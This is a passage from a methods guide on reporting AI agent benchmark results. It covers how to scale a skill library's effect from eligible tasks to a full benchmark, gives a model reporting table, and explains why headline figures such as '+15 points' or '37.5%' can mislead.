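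Agent evaluations need more than the five attributes. Zhang adds the unit of comparison, the number of runs per task and the coupling between the arms, since an evaluator can run the same task many times. Of the ten items on Zhang's reporting checklist, the most important for scaling are what each arm sees, the task population, the runs and their coupling, the assumptions behind a causal claim, and the results on both parts of the benchmark. Some other items, such as the quality of a skill search, have little bearing on scaling.

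For treatments that an agent may or may not use, Zhang asks for the trigger rate and the paired delta on both triggered and untriggered tasks. For a scaled result, the equivalent numbers are coverage and the effects on eligible and excluded tasks. The full-benchmark effect can replace either effect, because a reader can calculate the missing one. If no one ran the treated agent on the excluded tasks, the entry for their effect should be "not measured, assumed zero", because a bare zero would look like a measurement.

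Zhang's checklist has no separate items for task weights, an eligibility rule fixed before any run, or missing runs. A scaled estimate depends on all three, so a developer should add them. The checklist does include the library's size and version, which also matter for scaling because adding one skill can make more tasks eligible.

### A model report

For the running example, the table could look like this, assuming independent runs and no missing results:

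| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Treatment** | Skill library, version 1.0; same model, harness and limits in both arms |
| **Benchmark and weights** | 500 tasks, equal weights |
| **Eligibility rule** | Written before any run; the rule and the 100 task names are attached |
| **Coverage** | 20% |
| **Runs** | Baseline: one on each of the 500 tasks; treated agent: one on each of the 100 eligible tasks; arms run independently |
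| **Missing or replaced runs** | None in either arm |
| **Effect on eligible tasks** | +15.0 points, from 40% to 55%; 25 gains and 10 regressions; 95% interval 3.8 to 26.2 |
| **Effect on the other 400 tasks** | Not measured, assumed zero |
| **Scaled estimate for all 500 tasks** | +3.0 points; 95% interval 0.8 to 5.2 if the assumption holds |
| **Measured full score, baseline** | 60.0% |
| **Measured full score, with the library** | None |

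In words, the result could read:

> On the 100 tasks it could affect, the skill library raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 55%, a gain of 15 points (95% interval 4 to 26). If it has no effect on the other 400 tasks, where we did not test it, the gain over the whole benchmark is 3.0 points (0.8 to 5.2).

The intervals come from the standard errors calculated earlier. The developer could add the break-even value, which is the average loss on the other 400 tasks that would cancel the gain (3.75 points). Huang would also want the smallest difference that matters in practice to be reported, since a gain whose interval is above zero may still be too small to be useful.

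A standard one-line format can be ambiguous for a scaled result. Chandrahas designed the *evalci* library to print the difference, its interval, a p-value and the number of items, $n$. A developer who writes "+3.0 points, n = 500" implies that both arms attempted 500 tasks. Writing "n = 100" without mentioning the scaling makes +3.0 look like the effect on those 100 tasks. The line needs both task counts, as in "+3.0 points on 500 tasks, scaled from paired runs on 100".

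Suppose the developer later runs the library on the other 400 tasks, and the treated agent solves four fewer of them than the untreated agent. The measured full score is then 311/500, or 62.2%, and the measured gain is +2.2 points. With the 10% rate of chance flips used earlier, chance could easily produce a difference of four tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the zero-effect assumption. The developer should report +2.2 in its own row next to the scaled +3.0. Choosing the larger estimate after seeing both would bias the result upwards, so the developer should decide in advance which one is the main estimate.

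### Three misleading versions

The claim "The skill library improves the agent by 15 points on the benchmark" is misleading because the 15-point gain applies only to the 100 eligible tasks. Explaining this in an appendix doesn't help a reader who sees the claim only in an abstract or a chart.

**"With our library, the leading agent would score 78%."** This version adds the scaled gain of 3 points to another team's published 75%. The two teams may have used different harnesses, time limits or sets of tasks. Even if these matched, the gain would depend on which tasks the agent already solves. If the leading agent solves 95 of the 100 eligible tasks, the library can help it solve at most five more, which would add one point to its score on the whole benchmark.

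A gain that a developer measures on one model may be absent on another. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasised checking solutions thoroughly, and found that the same prompt did not benefit o3. Researchers also combine results from different sources. Zhang notes that the evaluation of Agentless, a system that repairs code, took other agents' scores from leaderboards or earlier reports without rerunning all the agents in one harness. Chandrahas gives a similar warning about his own analysis of nine models' exam scores, because it's unclear from the source whether one team ran every model. His software can calculate the uncertainty of such a comparison, but it can't correct for differences in how the teams tested.

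The 37.5% in "The skill library improves performance by 37.5%" is the relative gain on the eligible tasks, compared with 5% on the full benchmark. A reader could also take it to mean 37.5 points. Without the base, readers can't tell which meaning is right or convert one figure into another.

A relative figure can be hard to check even when the scores are available. In its GPT-5 post, OpenAI describes the model's 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, as a one-third reduction in error rate compared with o3. A table in the same post lists o3 at 79.6%, so the error rate fell from 20.4% to 12.0%, a reduction of 41%. OpenAI may have rounded loosely or used a different o3 score as the base. The same change is a gain of 8.4 points, or 10.6% more exercises solved. Giving both scores alongside the claim would have avoided the ambiguity.

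### Which effect to put first

The main argument for leading with the subset effect is that the developer measured it. It doesn't depend on the zero-effect assumption or the benchmark's weights. It is also more useful to readers whose work differs from the benchmark. If a company expects 80% of its work to resemble the eligible tasks and the rest to be unaffected, it can estimate its own gain as 0.8 × 15, or 12 points. It couldn't calculate this from the scaled gain of +3.0 alone.

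But the developer can make a subset effect larger by defining the subset more narrowly. Suppose the net gain of 15 tasks comes entirely from 50 of the 100 eligible tasks. If the developer counts only those 50 as eligible, the subset effect doubles to 30 points and coverage halves to 10%, while the full effect remains +3.0 points. Reporting the full effect first removes the incentive to narrow the subset.

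The full effect also allows a fair comparison between treatments with different reach, as it does for website features. For example, a retry rule might act on 400 tasks and raise the success rate on them by 5 points. Its subset effect would be a third of the library's, but its full effect would be +4.0 points, compared with the library's +3.0. If the two cost the same, a developer who can install only one and expects the benchmark's mix of tasks should prefer the retry rule.

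The case is stronger for leading with the full effect whenever a claim is about the benchmark or about switching on a treatment for every task, because readers who see a gain next to a benchmark's name will assume it applies to the whole benchmark. The developer should have a good reason for assuming zero effect on the excluded tasks, such as identical prompts, tools and limits in both arms, and should report the subset effect immediately after the full effect.

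If the assumption behind the scaled estimate is doubtful, the subset effect should come first, as in the model report, whose table gives no evidence about the other 400 tasks. The headline should name the subset, as in "+15 points on 100 eligible tasks", and the scaled estimate can follow with that assumption stated. A leaderboard of measured scores should not list the +15 or the projected 63% in its score column until the treated agent has run on all 500 tasks.
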